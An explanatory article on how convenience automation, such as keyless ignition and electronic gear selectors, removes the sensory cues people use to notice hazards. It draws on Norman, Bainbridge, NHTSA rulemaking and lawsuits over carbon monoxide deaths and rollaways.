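# Convenience automation that removes the sensory cues people rely on for safety

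## What safety cues are and how automation removes them

A safety cue is anything a person can see, hear, feel or smell that indicates a hazard or the state of a machine. The ignition key of an older car provides several. When the driver turns the key back, they feel the switch move and hear the engine stop. They then take the key with them, and having it in a pocket is good evidence that the engine is off. The key's angle also shows whether the car is in lock, accessory, start or run, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) noted in a proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011). A push button controls the engine with less effort but, NHTSA observed, without those physical cues.

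Automation that people adopt for convenience can remove safety cues without anyone deciding to remove them. This can happen in homes, aircraft and cars. It can also happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, programs, websites or devices.

### By-product cues and designed signals

Engine noise and the angle of a key are by-product cues, which are safety cues that nobody designed as signals. An engine makes noise because it burns fuel, and a key has an angle because the switch behind it turns. A designed signal, such as a chime, a light or an artificial sound, is a cue added to inform or warn. Cars with metal keys have both kinds of cue. To deter theft, a US federal standard requires an audible alert when the driver opens the door with the key still in the ignition.

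Researchers who study the sounds of household products make much the same distinction. In *Product Sound Design*, Langeveld, van Egmond and colleagues call the sounds of a product's own operation "consequential" and added sounds "intentional". *Basic Semantics of Product Sounds* gives the examples of a washing machine door's thud, which is consequential, and a microwave oven's ring, which is intentional. People use consequential sounds more than they realise. They can hear when a toothbrush battery is running down or a vacuum cleaner's bag is full.

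Designers easily lose by-product cues because no specification lists them. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) explained that a designer asked to automate a function is finished once the device performs it. Norman considered it perfectly natural that feedback to the people nearby looks unnecessary, because "the automation itself doesn't need it!"

Customers are unlikely to ask for the cue either. Langeveld and colleagues observe that users lack the words to explain what is right or wrong with a sound, and usually just call it unpleasant. An engineer who acts on such complaints will make the product quieter.

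An experiment with robots suggests that choosing sounds by what people like can remove noise that helps them locate a machine. In *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (Wessels, de Heuvel and colleagues, 2025), 24 people in virtual reality heard three seconds of operating noise from a moving robot they could not see, then pointed to where they thought it had stopped. They did worst with the HSR, a wheeled robot with a soft, low hum, and better with a whirring wheeled robot and a stomping four-legged one. The three robots' sounds were set to the same level, so loudness does not explain the result. Yet participants rated the HSR's sound as the least annoying and most trustworthy. A company that chose a robot by these ratings would have picked the one people find hardest to locate. The experiment does not show how many collisions that would cause, because participants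 only had to point, against the background noise of a quiet car park.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into these three levels. Her work has greatly influenced aviation and military operations, according to *Five AI paradoxes*, an article from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator.

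A pan of water on a gas burner illustrates all three. The cook is in the next room with the door open.

- Perception: the hiss of the gas lets the cook know that the burner is on. On a silent electric hob the cook may simply forget it.
- Understanding: the lid begins to rattle, and the cook realises that the water is boiling hard. Without the rattle, a cook who remembers the hob still does not know what state the pan is in.
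- Anticipation: the bubbling changes as the water gets low, and the cook can foresee that the pan will soon boil dry. Without that change, the cook knows that the water is boiling and has no idea how long it can go on.

A small lamp that lights whenever the hob is on would restore perception for anyone who can see it, but would do little for the other two levels. Designed signals often have this limit because a lamp or chime usually indicates only one fact, while the noise of a physical process changes with the process.

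### Four ways a cue disappears

A cue can disappear because the physical process becomes quiet, the person no longer performs the step, the person is elsewhere, or a summary replaces the raw signal.

When a process becomes quiet, the people around it still listen for the sound it used to make. This happens, for example, when an electric motor replaces a petrol engine. The loss matters most when the machine is out of sight because, as Wessels and colleagues point out about robots, sound may then be the only sign that it is there.

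A person who performs a step by hand gets information as a side effect, and loses it when the step is automated. The car key is one example. Another is the process plants that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote that operators who control a plant by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they look at as part of the task, though they may miss changes in the others. They also tend to see the results of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct many of their mistakes.

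In other cases the machine still makes the same sounds and smells, but the operator is no longer close enough to notice them. Norman cites Shoshana Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill, where operators had once roamed the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. Later they sat above it in an air-conditioned glass control room that kept out the sound. Their meters and displays did not give them the same information about the mill as being on the floor had.

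The paper mill is also partly a case of summary, since someone chose what the meters would show. Bainbridge discussed displays that show only the data relevant to one mode of operation, such as start-up or routine running. She warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. She thought it sensible to wire the main process information directly to its displays and use software displays for the quantitative detail.

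These routes can combine. An automatic controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault hides the fact that the fault is getting worse until it is beyond control. Nobody has a hand on the control to feel the increasing correction, and the instruments show the steady result but not the correction needed to maintain it. Norman gives the example of an airliner whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine.

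The routes call for different remedies. An artificial sound can replace engine noise for someone standing next to the car, but it won't help someone asleep upstairs, who needs either a message that reaches the bedroom or a car that switches itself off.

Removing a cue can also help people. *A fast sound power prediction tool for genset noise using machine learning* (2025), a paper on electric generators, lists permanent hearing loss, raised blood pressure and disturbed sleep among the effects of machine noise. Quieter traffic benefits anyone who lives beside a busy road, even if it makes cars harder to hear. The mill operators got quiet and cool air. Norman grants that isolating a crew from the details of flying contributes to safety, because it lowers their workload and reduces reliance on people, who are inconsistent and make mistakes.

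### Norman and Bainbridge on the cause

Norman's 1990 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* defends automation against the charge that there is too much of it. Accidents happen, he argued, because automatic equipment gives people inadequate feedback and does not interact with them properly. He asks the reader to imagine an airline captain who hands over control either by switching on the autopilot or by having the first officer fly by hand. From the captain's seat, both are a kind of automation. When something starts to go wrong, the autopilot compensates silently, whereas the first officer would probably keep the captain informed by remarking, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

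He also describes a 1979 accident that did not involve automation, in which a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to Cape Cod. The first officer had called out that they were too low, and the captain had not answered. The captain rarely answered, so the first officer did not realise that this time he was incapacitated, possibly dead. Missing feedback can therefore cause a crash without automation, although the example does not show whether automation makes missing feedback more common.

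Norman thought existing equipment was a problem because it had an intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the work in normal conditions but could not handle every abnormal one, and it was not intelligent enough to comment on events as a colleague does. He therefore argued that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. He wanted equipment to give continual, unobtrusive feedback, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build this. Adding alarms would not solve the problem, because they bring nuisance alerts (warnings that sound when the person already knows the state or nothing is wrong) and alert fatigue, the decline in response to warnings that are frequent and mostly unneeded.

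Bainbridge traced the problem to how work is divided between operators and automation. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest. This is an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and people do both of these badly. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

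Taking over is no easier. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in suddenly has not had that time, and is likely to be stepping in when the process is behaving strangely and demands more skill than usual.

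Bainbridge and Norman agree on a good deal. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which requires feedback, and Norman wrote that he accepted the usual analyses of automation's problems but drew the opposite conclusion from them. They differ mainly on what happens when a designer restores a lost cue. If Norman is right, the person recovers most of what they had, whereas Bainbridge's view implies that the cue may reach someone who has stopped paying attention and is out of practice.

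Norman's account seems to fit a driver getting out of a car better. Switching off an engine takes no skill, and a driver who hears it running knows what to do. Drivers also don't have to keep listening for the engine, so the half-hour limit on visual attention hardly applies. Bainbridge's account fits better when a person must take over a difficult task at short notice. Norman later moved some way towards it in an essay on automated cars, where he summed up the earlier paper as an argument that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn complacency. Better feedback alone might not prevent that complacency. Endsley revisited Bainbridge's list in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) and found that the original warnings still hold for AI, and that AI adds difficulties of its own because it takes on cognitive tasks and its limitations are opaque.

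### Interlocks, automatic safeguards and automation bias

If people are poor monitors, a designer can try to make safety depend less on what they notice. An interlock does this by blocking an unsafe step until the person has taken a safe one. In a car with an automatic transmission, for example, the key will not come out of the ignition unless the transmission is in park. A driver who has forgotten to shift feels the key stick, so this interlock also works as a cue.

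An automatic safeguard makes a system safe without relying on a person to notice a problem or act. One example is an engine that shuts itself off after a set time, which NHTSA listed among the options it had considered for keyless cars. Bainbridge called automatic shut-down the straightforward solution when stopping is simple and cheap. It doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because a person or an automatic system has to keep flying it.

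Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's actions or output over other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission become more likely as by-product cues disappear. For example, drivers who can hear the engine don't need a chime to know that it is running, but if the engine is silent, they may take the absence of a chime as proof that it is off.

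People sometimes keep trusting an automated system despite evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

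## Keyless ignition and carbon monoxide deaths

Keyless ignition lets a driver start and stop a car by pressing a button instead of finding and turning a key, as long as the car detects the driver's fob, a small radio transmitter. It also lets a driver park in a garage attached to the house, take the fob indoors and go to bed with the engine still running. The exhaust contains carbon monoxide, a gas without colour or smell that can spread through the house overnight and deprive the heart and brain of oxygen.

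Fred Schaub, a former New York detective, drove into the garage of his Florida home one summer morning in 2017 and went indoors with the fob. Someone found him dead in bed 29 hours later. *Deadly Convenience* (Jeans and De Puy Kamp, 2018), a New York Times investigation, quotes his son, who said that after 75 years of driving Schaub thought the car would be off if he took the key with him, as it would have been with a metal key.

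### Parking with a key and with a fob

After shifting into park, a driver with a key normally has to turn it to the off position before pulling it out, while a driver with a fob presses a button and gets out. The difference matters mainly when drivers forget to switch off, because the driver with the key then comes across several signs of the mistake on the way indoors.

| After forgetting to switch off, the driver... | With a key | With a fob |
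|---|---|---|
| looks at the control | The key is in the ignition, at the "run" angle | The button is in the same position as when the engine is off |
| gathers their things | The key won't come out until the driver turns it back | The fob is already in a pocket or bag |
| opens the door | The engine is audible, if it is loud enough | The engine is audible, if it is loud enough |
| reaches the house | The car key is missing, perhaps with the house key on the same ring | The fob is there as usual |

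Engine noise is the main incidental cue left to tell a driver that a keyless car is running, and engines have become quieter. The owner of a 2007 Lexus complained to NHTSA that its engine ran "in virtual silence". The owner had left the fob in the car, closed the garage door and gone to bed. A carbon monoxide alarm went off at about 2:15 a.m., and the owner found the garage full of fumes and the car extremely hot to touch.

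The Lexus owner also complained that no chime had sounded when the door opened. Federal rules require an alert when the key is left in the ignition, but not if the engine is running. As NHTSA explained, the original reasoning was that a driver who leaves the engine running must have left the key behind on purpose. That was a fair assumption when the driver could hear the engine and see the key, but it fails when the fob is in the driver's pocket and the driver believes the engine is off.

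A hybrid car can be on without making any engine noise. A couple with three children told NHTSA that they had sometimes forgotten to switch theirs off while unloading groceries or helping the children, because it was running silently on its battery. Even a driver who listened before going indoors would have heard nothing and wrongly concluded that the car was off. The petrol engine can start by itself later, when the battery runs low. The couple found out that theirs had done so when the carbon monoxide alarm sounded in the garage, which was below their bedroom.

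Once the driver is in the house, few safety cues remain. One is the smell of exhaust, which Michael Sobik noticed when a bad dream woke him in Florida in 2015. His wife's Lexus had been running in the garage all night, and by then the gas had impaired his thinking. Jeans and De Puy Kamp describe how he stumbled to the garage, opened its door, and went back into the house, unable to make sense of the smell or of what was happening. He managed to drag his wife outside, and both survived with severe brain injuries.

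### Counting the deaths

No US agency keeps a full record of these deaths. NHTSA's main crash databases exclude them because a car idling in a garage is not in traffic. For its 2011 proposal, the agency searched a newer database of incidents off the road and found no keyless vehicles. It relied on complaints from owners, but only four complaints in ten years concerned carbon monoxide and keyless cars. In both of the complaints it quoted, a home alarm had warned the family in time. NHTSA pointed out that people without alarms may not have survived to file a complaint.

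Jeans and De Puy Kamp identified 28 deaths and 45 injuries from 2006 to May 2018, using news reports, lawsuits, police and fire records, and incidents tracked by advocacy groups. The first victims appear to have been a Florida couple, aged 70 and 89, who died in 2006 after leaving a Toyota Avalon running. Through 2016, NHTSA had investigated only four fatal incidents.

The Times's count is probably too low, since it would miss any death where nobody recorded the car's ignition type. Toyota and Lexus models accounted for almost half of the casualties, but that doesn't show that they were more dangerous than other keyless cars, because the comparison depends on how many keyless cars of each make were on the road.

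The deaths continued after 2018. An 81-year-old woman and an 88-year-old man died in Sarasota, Florida, in 2019, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Has the Most Keyless Ignition Related Deaths, But Takes no Action*. Their 2017 Avalon had run until it was out of fuel. *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*, an article in the same safety consultancy's The Safety Record, mentions further cases in Missouri, Florida and Georgia after the 2021 law on shut-offs.

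None of these counts compares keyless cars with keyed ones. A proper comparison would divide the deaths from each kind of car left running in a garage by the number of cars of that kind in use. It would also have to account for differences between their owners, because keyless ignition began as a luxury feature and its early buyers may have been older than average and more likely to have an attached garage.

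Without that comparison, nobody can say how much keyless ignition raises the risk, or how many of the 28 people would have lived if their cars had used a key. Deaths may have increased simply because more cars had keyless ignition. According to NHTSA, production rose from 5,000 vehicles in model year 2002 to over 1.2 million in 2008, and The Safety Record reports that push-button ignition was standard on 91 percent of new vehicles in 2019. The advocacy group Kids and Car Safety writes in *Automatic Shut-Off* that the risk "has drastically increased" with keyless ignition. That may be true, but a list of cases isn't enough to show it.

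The closest comparison of keyless and keyed cars comes from Palm Beach County, Florida, where the fire department noticed a spike in incidents as keyless ignition spread. Jeans and De Puy Kamp report that most of the vehicles behind the county's carbon monoxide incidents in 2016 and 2017 were keyless, which means that some people left keyed cars running too. Keyless ignition was standard in only a little over half of new vehicles in 2018, so its share of all cars on the road was smaller. This suggests that keyless cars accounted for more than their share of the incidents, although the county has many older residents and the cars in its garages may not have been typical.

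The individual cases are better evidence that keyless ignition caused some of the deaths. Schaub took his fob indoors and apparently concluded that the car was off, a mistake a driver can hardly make with a metal key. The Lexus owner's case is weaker evidence, since a driver can also leave a metal key in the ignition with the engine running. The Times's total does not separate these two situations.

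### NHTSA's 2011 proposal

In January 2011 the Society of Automotive Engineers, which writes voluntary standards for the car industry, recommended an alert for drivers who leave a keyless car running. The alert could be a sound or a light, of no specified volume or duration, and a car that switched itself off would not need one. NHTSA drew on this recommendation for the rule it proposed that December, but wanted more specific requirements that it could enforce.

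Under the proposal, a designed signal would sound outside the car if three conditions held:

- the driver's door had opened;
- the fob was no longer in the car;
- the engine was running, or could start by itself, as in a hybrid on battery power.

The sound would have to reach at least 85 decibels one metre from the car and last one second. NHTSA took the volume from an existing standard for threshold warnings on vehicle wheelchair lifts.

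NHTSA based the alert's duration on walking speed. A person walking at three miles an hour covers three feet in less than a second. The agency assumed that anyone who had gone that far without turning back had left the engine running intentionally, perhaps for a passenger or a repair, and that a longer sound would be a nuisance. It proposed a one-minute alert for a car left out of park, which might roll away, because this is more dangerous to bystanders and less often deliberate than leaving the engine running.

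The calculation shows where the driver will be after one second, but not whether the driver has heard the sound, understood it and chosen to ignore it. Someone carrying a child and groceries could easily be three feet away before realising that the beep was about the engine. NHTSA asked the public whether one second was long enough, and whether a recorded voice telling the driver to turn off the engine would work better.

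NHTSA acknowledged another weakness in the alert. The car would assume the driver had left only if the fob had, so no external alert would sound if the fob stayed in the cup holder. The agency thought drivers were especially likely to leave the fob in the car in their own garage, which is also where carbon monoxide is most likely to reach people who are asleep. It estimated that detecting the driver directly would cost $4 per car with a seat-belt sensor or $12 with a weight sensor in the seat, and asked for comments on whether this was worth the money.

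NHTSA also proposed to end the running-engine exception for keyless ignition, so a chime would still have sounded inside the car if a driver left the fob behind. But the standard doesn't set a volume or duration for that chime.

NHTSA knew some manufacturers already offered an automatic shut-off, set to 15 minutes, half an hour or longer. It decided not to require one because it could not find a time limit that would suit everyone. Some owners leave a pet in the car with the air conditioning on while they shop. Others sleep in the car for hours with the heating running, or keep the engine going in extreme cold for fear that it won't start again. NHTSA also noted that some shut-offs worked only after the fob had left the car, so they would not have helped the Lexus owner. It believed the new alert would make drivers notice the problem as they left.

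In some cars, remote start, which lets a driver start the engine from a distance, already shut the engine off after a set time if the driver did not get in. A time limit is easier to accept with remote start because the car is probably empty. When a driver gets out of a running car, a passenger or a dog may still be inside, and a system that only tracks the fob cannot detect them.

### Objections from carmakers and safety advocates

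The car industry opposed the rule, mainly on the grounds that NHTSA lacked evidence. Jeans and De Puy Kamp report that a trade group argued that owners' complaints did not meet the standard of evidence in federal vehicle-safety law. NHTSA had extended the comment period after another industry body, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, petitioned it. According to The Safety Record, carmakers worried that such a loud sound would annoy their customers.

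The complaint about evidence had some merit. NHTSA had written that owners' reports were not a random sample, that nobody had investigated most of the cases, and that it could not confirm that the type of ignition had contributed. It defended the proposal as an inexpensive precaution against an emerging problem. Waiting for good statistics from the usual crash databases would not have helped, because those databases do not cover parked cars.

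NHTSA put the cost at less than $500,000 a year for the whole industry. Spread over the 1.2 million keyless vehicles produced in model year 2008, that is about 40 cents each. Preventing one serious injury every three years would have justified the expense. The estimate depended on most cars already having equipment that could make the sound. Chrysler's engineers had looked at an external chime in 2011 and put its cost at $5 a car.

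Safety advocates thought the proposal did too little. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies told NHTSA in *Keyless Ignition Comments* (2012) that effective warnings were necessary but "only part of the design solution", and asked the agency to reconsider an automatic cut-off. The consultancy's newsletter, The Safety Record, later added that NHTSA itself had once regarded an unattended idling car as a hazard.

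The two sides partly disagreed about which error matters more. A shut-off that stops an engine someone wanted running slightly inconveniences many people and may occasionally put someone in danger. An engine left on by accident usually just wastes fuel, but in an attached garage it can kill a family. NHTSA gave considerable weight to the inconvenience, although it had no figures for how often either error happened.

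NHTSA examined seven carmakers' keyless systems in 2013 and 2014 but ended the inquiry without reaching a conclusion. By 2018 it had postponed the proposed rule three times, and Jeans and De Puy Kamp counted at least 21 deaths in the meantime. The agency said it was relying on carmakers to add warnings voluntarily.

Some Mazdas warned drivers with six double beeps inside and outside the car, while Toyotas gave three beeps outside and one inside. Toyota started its own investigation after an employee drove 250 miles to Chicago in 2007 and discovered that the fob was still in Michigan. Its engineers concluded that the warnings were inadequate. A quality manager testified that the North American team had suggested flashing lights and a distinctive tone, but that the company had rejected them.

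### Fiat Chrysler's internal study

Engineers at Chrysler, later Fiat Chrysler, studied how drivers make this mistake and what might prevent it. Their study became public through a lawsuit. The account here comes from The Safety Record, whose publisher had been pressing for a shut-off since at least 2012 and chose the documents to argue for regulation. Its long quotations from company emails are therefore stronger evidence than its commentary.

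In 2012 Lori Rodner, an engineer who worked on how drivers interact with the car, assembled a team of 14 to study why people left keyless cars running. The team emailed Chrysler employees in Auburn Hills, Michigan, asking anyone who had done it to reply. They received 160 responses immediately and more than 300 eventually. Two further surveys, one sent to owners of Chrysler's keyless cars, raised the total to 599. The employee survey was only for people who had made the mistake, so it can't show what proportion of drivers do. Still, more than 300 reports from one company's staff is a lot for an error that had led to four complaints to NHTSA in ten years.

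Respondents wanted the car to make it clear if the engine was still running when they got out. They also wanted a clear sign each time they switched the engine off, so that they could be confident it had stopped even when they were distracted or in a hurry.

The team then had 77 employees rate how noticeable the alerts were inside and outside seven competing models. The Hyundai Genesis rated highest, but the team concluded that even its chime "was not effective in either situation". Raters said it was too quiet and too short, and that they could not tell what it meant or where it was coming from. They had been listening for a chime, so a distracted driver would probably do worse.

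Rodner's team scored possible solutions on whether they would help hurried or distracted drivers without annoying them, and still allow a driver to leave the engine on deliberately. It recommended a combination:

- a cue every time the driver turns the engine off;
- a reminder if the engine is still running;
- an automatic shut-off.

The cue at switch-off would restore the confirmation that the metal key had provided. Used alone, though, it would require a driver who forgot to press the button to notice the missing sound. The reminder would alert some of these drivers, and the shut-off would cover those who missed the reminder.

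Fiat Chrysler did not adopt the shut-off across its range. Neil Borkowicz, an engineering manager, explained the difficulty in a November 2013 email. He agreed that drivers who left their cars running were too distracted to notice the lit instrument panel, the radio, the engine or, in some Asian makes, an external chime. "The only way to prevent these cases", he wrote, was to shut the car off. But if he left his 85-year-old mother in the car in winter while he went into a shop, he was sure she would not press a button in time to keep the engine running. He also imagined a mother in a snowstorm, in a car with a weak battery, who missed the button because she had turned round to a crying baby and then could not restart the car.

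The snowstorm is the more serious of his examples, because being stranded in the cold can be dangerous. A seat sensor might solve the grandmother example. NHTSA had noted that most cars could already detect someone in the front passenger seat, because the airbag system required it, but those sensors would not detect a baby in the back. A longer time limit would make an unwanted shut-off less likely but would let more exhaust build up in a garage.

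Other documents show that both owners and company staff misunderstood the system. The Safety Record examined 47 complaints about keyless ignition. In 17 of them, the company had given a substantive answer about how the system worked, and 12 of those answers were wrong. When several owners asked whether a running engine would eventually stop by itself, staff told them it would, sometimes citing a 30-minute timer in the owner's manual. That timer applied only when the engine was already off and the electrical system was still on. An owner who believed the answer would have had less reason to check that the engine was off.

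In 2016 another engineer, Muqtada Husain, asked colleagues why the company couldn't use a 30-minute limit, given that cars were getting quieter and drivers more distracted. The 2018 Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid was the company's first keyless model with a shut-off.

### The court's ruling in *Lawson v. FCA*

These documents came out in a lawsuit over the death of Lee Trinkle Lawson in July 2017. Lawson had left a 2016 Dodge Journey running in his basement garage with the fob in his pocket, and the fumes overcame him while he slept upstairs. In August 2021 Michael Urbanski, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled for Fiat Chrysler without a trial. He found that the car met federal safety standards and industry standards, and that the plaintiffs had not provided enough evidence that consumers expected a keyless car to shut itself down.

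The Safety Record argues that the complaints contradict the judge on what consumers expected. The complaints show that some owners had this expectation, but they came from people the system had surprised, and most owners may never have thought about it. The ruling does not settle whether the design was safe enough. The car met the federal standard, but NHTSA had proposed strengthening that standard ten years earlier because of deaths like Lawson's.

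### Voluntary shut-offs and home alarms

Ford and General Motors introduced shut-offs in 2012, for their 2013 models. The Safety Record notes that they were designing them while the industry was opposing NHTSA's rule. General Motors reported a cost of $5 per car when it added a shut-off to existing cars in a 2015 recall. In 2019, shortly after the Sarasota deaths, Toyota announced a shut-off for its 2020 models. These systems typically stop the engine after 30 minutes to an hour. They warn the driver first and allow the engine to be kept running, for example when there is a dog in the car.

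Three large companies sell cars with this feature, which weakens NHTSA's 2011 argument that no time limit could work. Drivers who want more time can ask for it. But Ford told Jeans and De Puy Kamp that its engines stop after 30 minutes of idling if the fob is not in the vehicle. If that is right, a driver who leaves the fob in the cup holder gets no protection. Cars without a shut-off also won't get one unless their maker recalls them, and many older cars are still on the road.

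A home carbon monoxide alarm detects the gas itself, so it works wherever the fob is and with any make or age of car. It can also wake someone asleep upstairs. But somebody has to buy and maintain it, and it sounds only after the gas has begun to build up.

In 2015, Palm Beach County's fire department began giving residents alarms and garage signs that read "Carbon Monoxide Kills. Is Your Car Off?" From March 2016 to October 2017, the department recorded a 30 percent fall in carbon monoxide incidents involving vehicles. Jeans and De Puy Kamp write that the tactic appears to have worked. It may have, but there was no comparison with a similar county that had no campaign, and publicity about the deaths and the growing number of cars with shut-offs could also have contributed. The figures also don't separate the effect of the signs from that of the alarms. A sign might remind someone to go back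 and switch off the engine, but an alarm wouldn't stop them from leaving it on.

### The 2021 law and the missing rule

Congress overrode NHTSA's choice in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on November 15, 2021. Section 24205 set a November 2023 deadline for the agency to issue a rule requiring keyless cars with combustion engines to shut off automatically after idling for a set period.

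NHTSA missed the deadline. In its *Rulemaking Status Report*, sent to Congress in December 2024, the agency said it was still researching how long an engine can idle before carbon monoxide becomes a danger. It was also studying existing shut-offs and their possible unintended consequences. In 2011 it had looked for a time limit that would suit drivers' habits. The new research starts from how the gas behaves in an enclosed space, and may lead to a shorter limit than some drivers would like. The 30 minutes to an hour that current cars allow could prove too long for a small, closed garage.

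NHTSA planned to publish a new proposal in the summer of 2025. That November, ten senators complained in a letter that the proposal had still not appeared (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked the agency to confirm that the law still applied despite an executive order requiring agencies to withdraw ten regulations for each new one.

It is unclear whether the rule has advanced since then. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that NHTSA had 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. At the last official count, in December 2024, the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress had ordered in three transport laws since 2012. The Department of Transportation published a new regulatory agenda in July 2026. The law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) concludes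 that self-driving vehicles have become the priority and that most other vehicle rules will have to wait.

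## Electronic gear selectors and cars that roll away

A driver holding a metal ignition key knew that the engine was off and the transmission was in park. Keyless ignition took away both assurances. Some drivers unknowingly left engines running, which led to carbon monoxide deaths. A car that isn't in park can also roll after the driver gets out and crush the driver or anyone else in its way. Some carmakers also replaced the gear lever with an electronic control, and with some designs drivers could no longer see or feel which gear they had chosen.

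### The interlock between the key and park

The old interlock held the key in the ignition until the transmission was in park, and held the lever in park until the key was back in the ignition. According to The Safety Record, a federal standard has required the first of these functions since 1991. Under the test procedure in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, a tester starts the car, moves the selector to every position except park where it will stay by itself, and tries to remove the key.

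In 2006 NHTSA expanded the standard's definition of a key from a physical object to include "an electronic code" that lets the driver start the car. The interlock rule then applied to the code as well, and drivers can't see where a code is. NHTSA explained in a footnote to its 2011 proposal that a car complies as long as the code can stay inside it, even if the driver carries the fob away.

In many cars, if the driver presses the button to stop the engine while the car is in drive, the car switches to its accessory setting, which leaves some of the electrics on and keeps the code in the ignition module. The driver hears the engine stop, takes the fob and leaves. The Safety Record calls the definition a loophole and argues that drivers are largely unaware of what the car is doing.

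In 2008, Chrysler recalled some Dodge Challengers because a driver could switch off the engine while the car was out of park and walk away with the fob. Chrysler, at least, considered this a violation of the standard. Safety Research & Strategies' *Kia's Recall to Address Rollaways in Half a Million SUVs* describes the remedy as software that kept the engine running unless the car was in park.

By 2011 NHTSA had received six complaints about keyless cars that rolled away, and three from drivers who realised theirs could have. One owner stopped an Audi at a library, pressed the button twice and got out before noticing the car was moving. As the owner tried to climb back in, the open door struck a bin and knocked them over. A rear wheel then dragged them across a kerb and stopped on their foot.

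NHTSA could have proposed Chrysler's remedy for every keyless car, but it objected that drivers might then walk away with the engine running and risk carbon monoxide poisoning. Safety Research & Strategies replied that this argument "makes no sense", because preventing drivers from shutting off the engine outside park was central to the standard.

The agency proposed two sounds instead, both of at least 85 decibels. One would start inside the car as soon as the driver pressed the stop button with the car out of park, and continue until they shifted into park. The other would sound outside for a minute if someone took the fob out of a stationary car that was not in park. The inside alert was better timed than the one in the car industry's voluntary standard, which waits for the door to open, because drivers would hear it while still in their seats. But drivers who left the engine running on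 purpose would never trigger it. The proposal, which also included an alert for running engines, stalled.

### Creep as a cue

A petrol car with an automatic transmission creeps in drive or reverse when the driver lifts off the brake, and this movement usually alerts drivers who forget to shift into park before they get out. Hybrids can be designed not to creep. In 2003 NHTSA proposed requiring them to creep as a cue to the driver, but it dropped the requirement from the final rule in 2005.

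Creep can also disappear on a slope, where the engine's push may be just enough to hold the car still. Safety Research & Strategies' *Technology Has Made Rollaways Easier; Technology Can Prevent Them* describes a death in Connecticut in 2018. A grandmother had parked her Nissan Altima in her driveway and left the engine running for heat until her grandson woke up. The car was still in drive but wasn't moving. She got out, took the boy from his seat and reached in to switch off the engine. That removed the force holding the car, which rolled backwards and killed her.

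In another case, a Pennsylvania couple could not open the boot of their Toyota Avalon Hybrid, which was running on a sloping driveway. An interlock kept the boot shut because the car was out of park. Neither of them realised this, and the car rolled over the woman and killed her. The locked boot could have alerted them if they had known what it meant.

### Fiat Chrysler's monostable shifter

A conventional gear lever stays where the driver puts it, so its position shows the gear. An electronic selector sends a request to a computer, which makes the shift. The selector can be a dial, a row of buttons or a lever that moves differently from a conventional one. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, notes that dials and buttons take up less space, leaving room for storage or a phone charger.

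In 2011 Fiat Chrysler began building cars with a monostable shifter, a lever that springs back to the centre after the driver nudges it to request a gear. It looks much like an ordinary lever, but its position is the same in park, reverse, neutral and drive, so the driver has to read a lit letter on the knob or a display on the dashboard to find out which gear the car is in. If the driver requested park while the car was moving faster than 1.2 miles per hour, the car might go into neutral instead, to protect the transmission.

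One owner complained in 2014 that the lever gave no "positional" indication of the gear, and argued that a car with nobody in the driver's seat shouldn't move. Chrysler's customer service promised to consider the suggestion. The company adopted a similar remedy less than two years later.

NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry in August 2015 after 14 complaints about Jeep Grand Cherokees. In February 2016 it began a fuller investigation, EA16-002, which also covered the Dodge Charger and Chrysler 300. By then it knew of 121 crashes and 30 injuries, including three fractured pelvises and a ruptured bladder. A further 325 people had reported difficulty shifting into park. The agency had also tested the lever, and its *ODI Resume* (2016), the summary that opened the investigation, described the lever as "not intuitive" and its tactile and visual feedback as poor.

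When NHTSA closed the case in June 2016, it had counted 686 complaints, 266 crashes and 68 injuries. That is about one reported crash for every 3,000 of the 811,586 vehicles. News of the recall in April may have prompted owners to report older incidents, so the rise since February doesn't mean the cars were becoming more dangerous. In the closing *ODI Resume* (2016), the agency cited field data showing that drivers made more errors when shifting to park with this design, and that more cars rolled away under power. It thought the lever broke several basic rules for vehicle controls, including that they should work the way people expect.

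NHTSA's interviews with owners revealed two kinds of accident. Some drivers had left the engine running on purpose and believed the car was in park. Others had pressed the button to switch the engine off, but the engine would not switch off unless the car was in park. These drivers got out without noticing that the engine was still running, because it was quiet at idle.

The second kind is relevant to the earlier dispute about the Challenger's remedy, which kept the engine running to remind drivers to shift into Park, as a stuck key had done. A running engine is a weaker reminder because drivers can easily walk away from a quiet one, whereas they couldn't take a stuck key with them. NHTSA's 2011 objection turned out to be reasonable, although the agency's concern was carbon monoxide.

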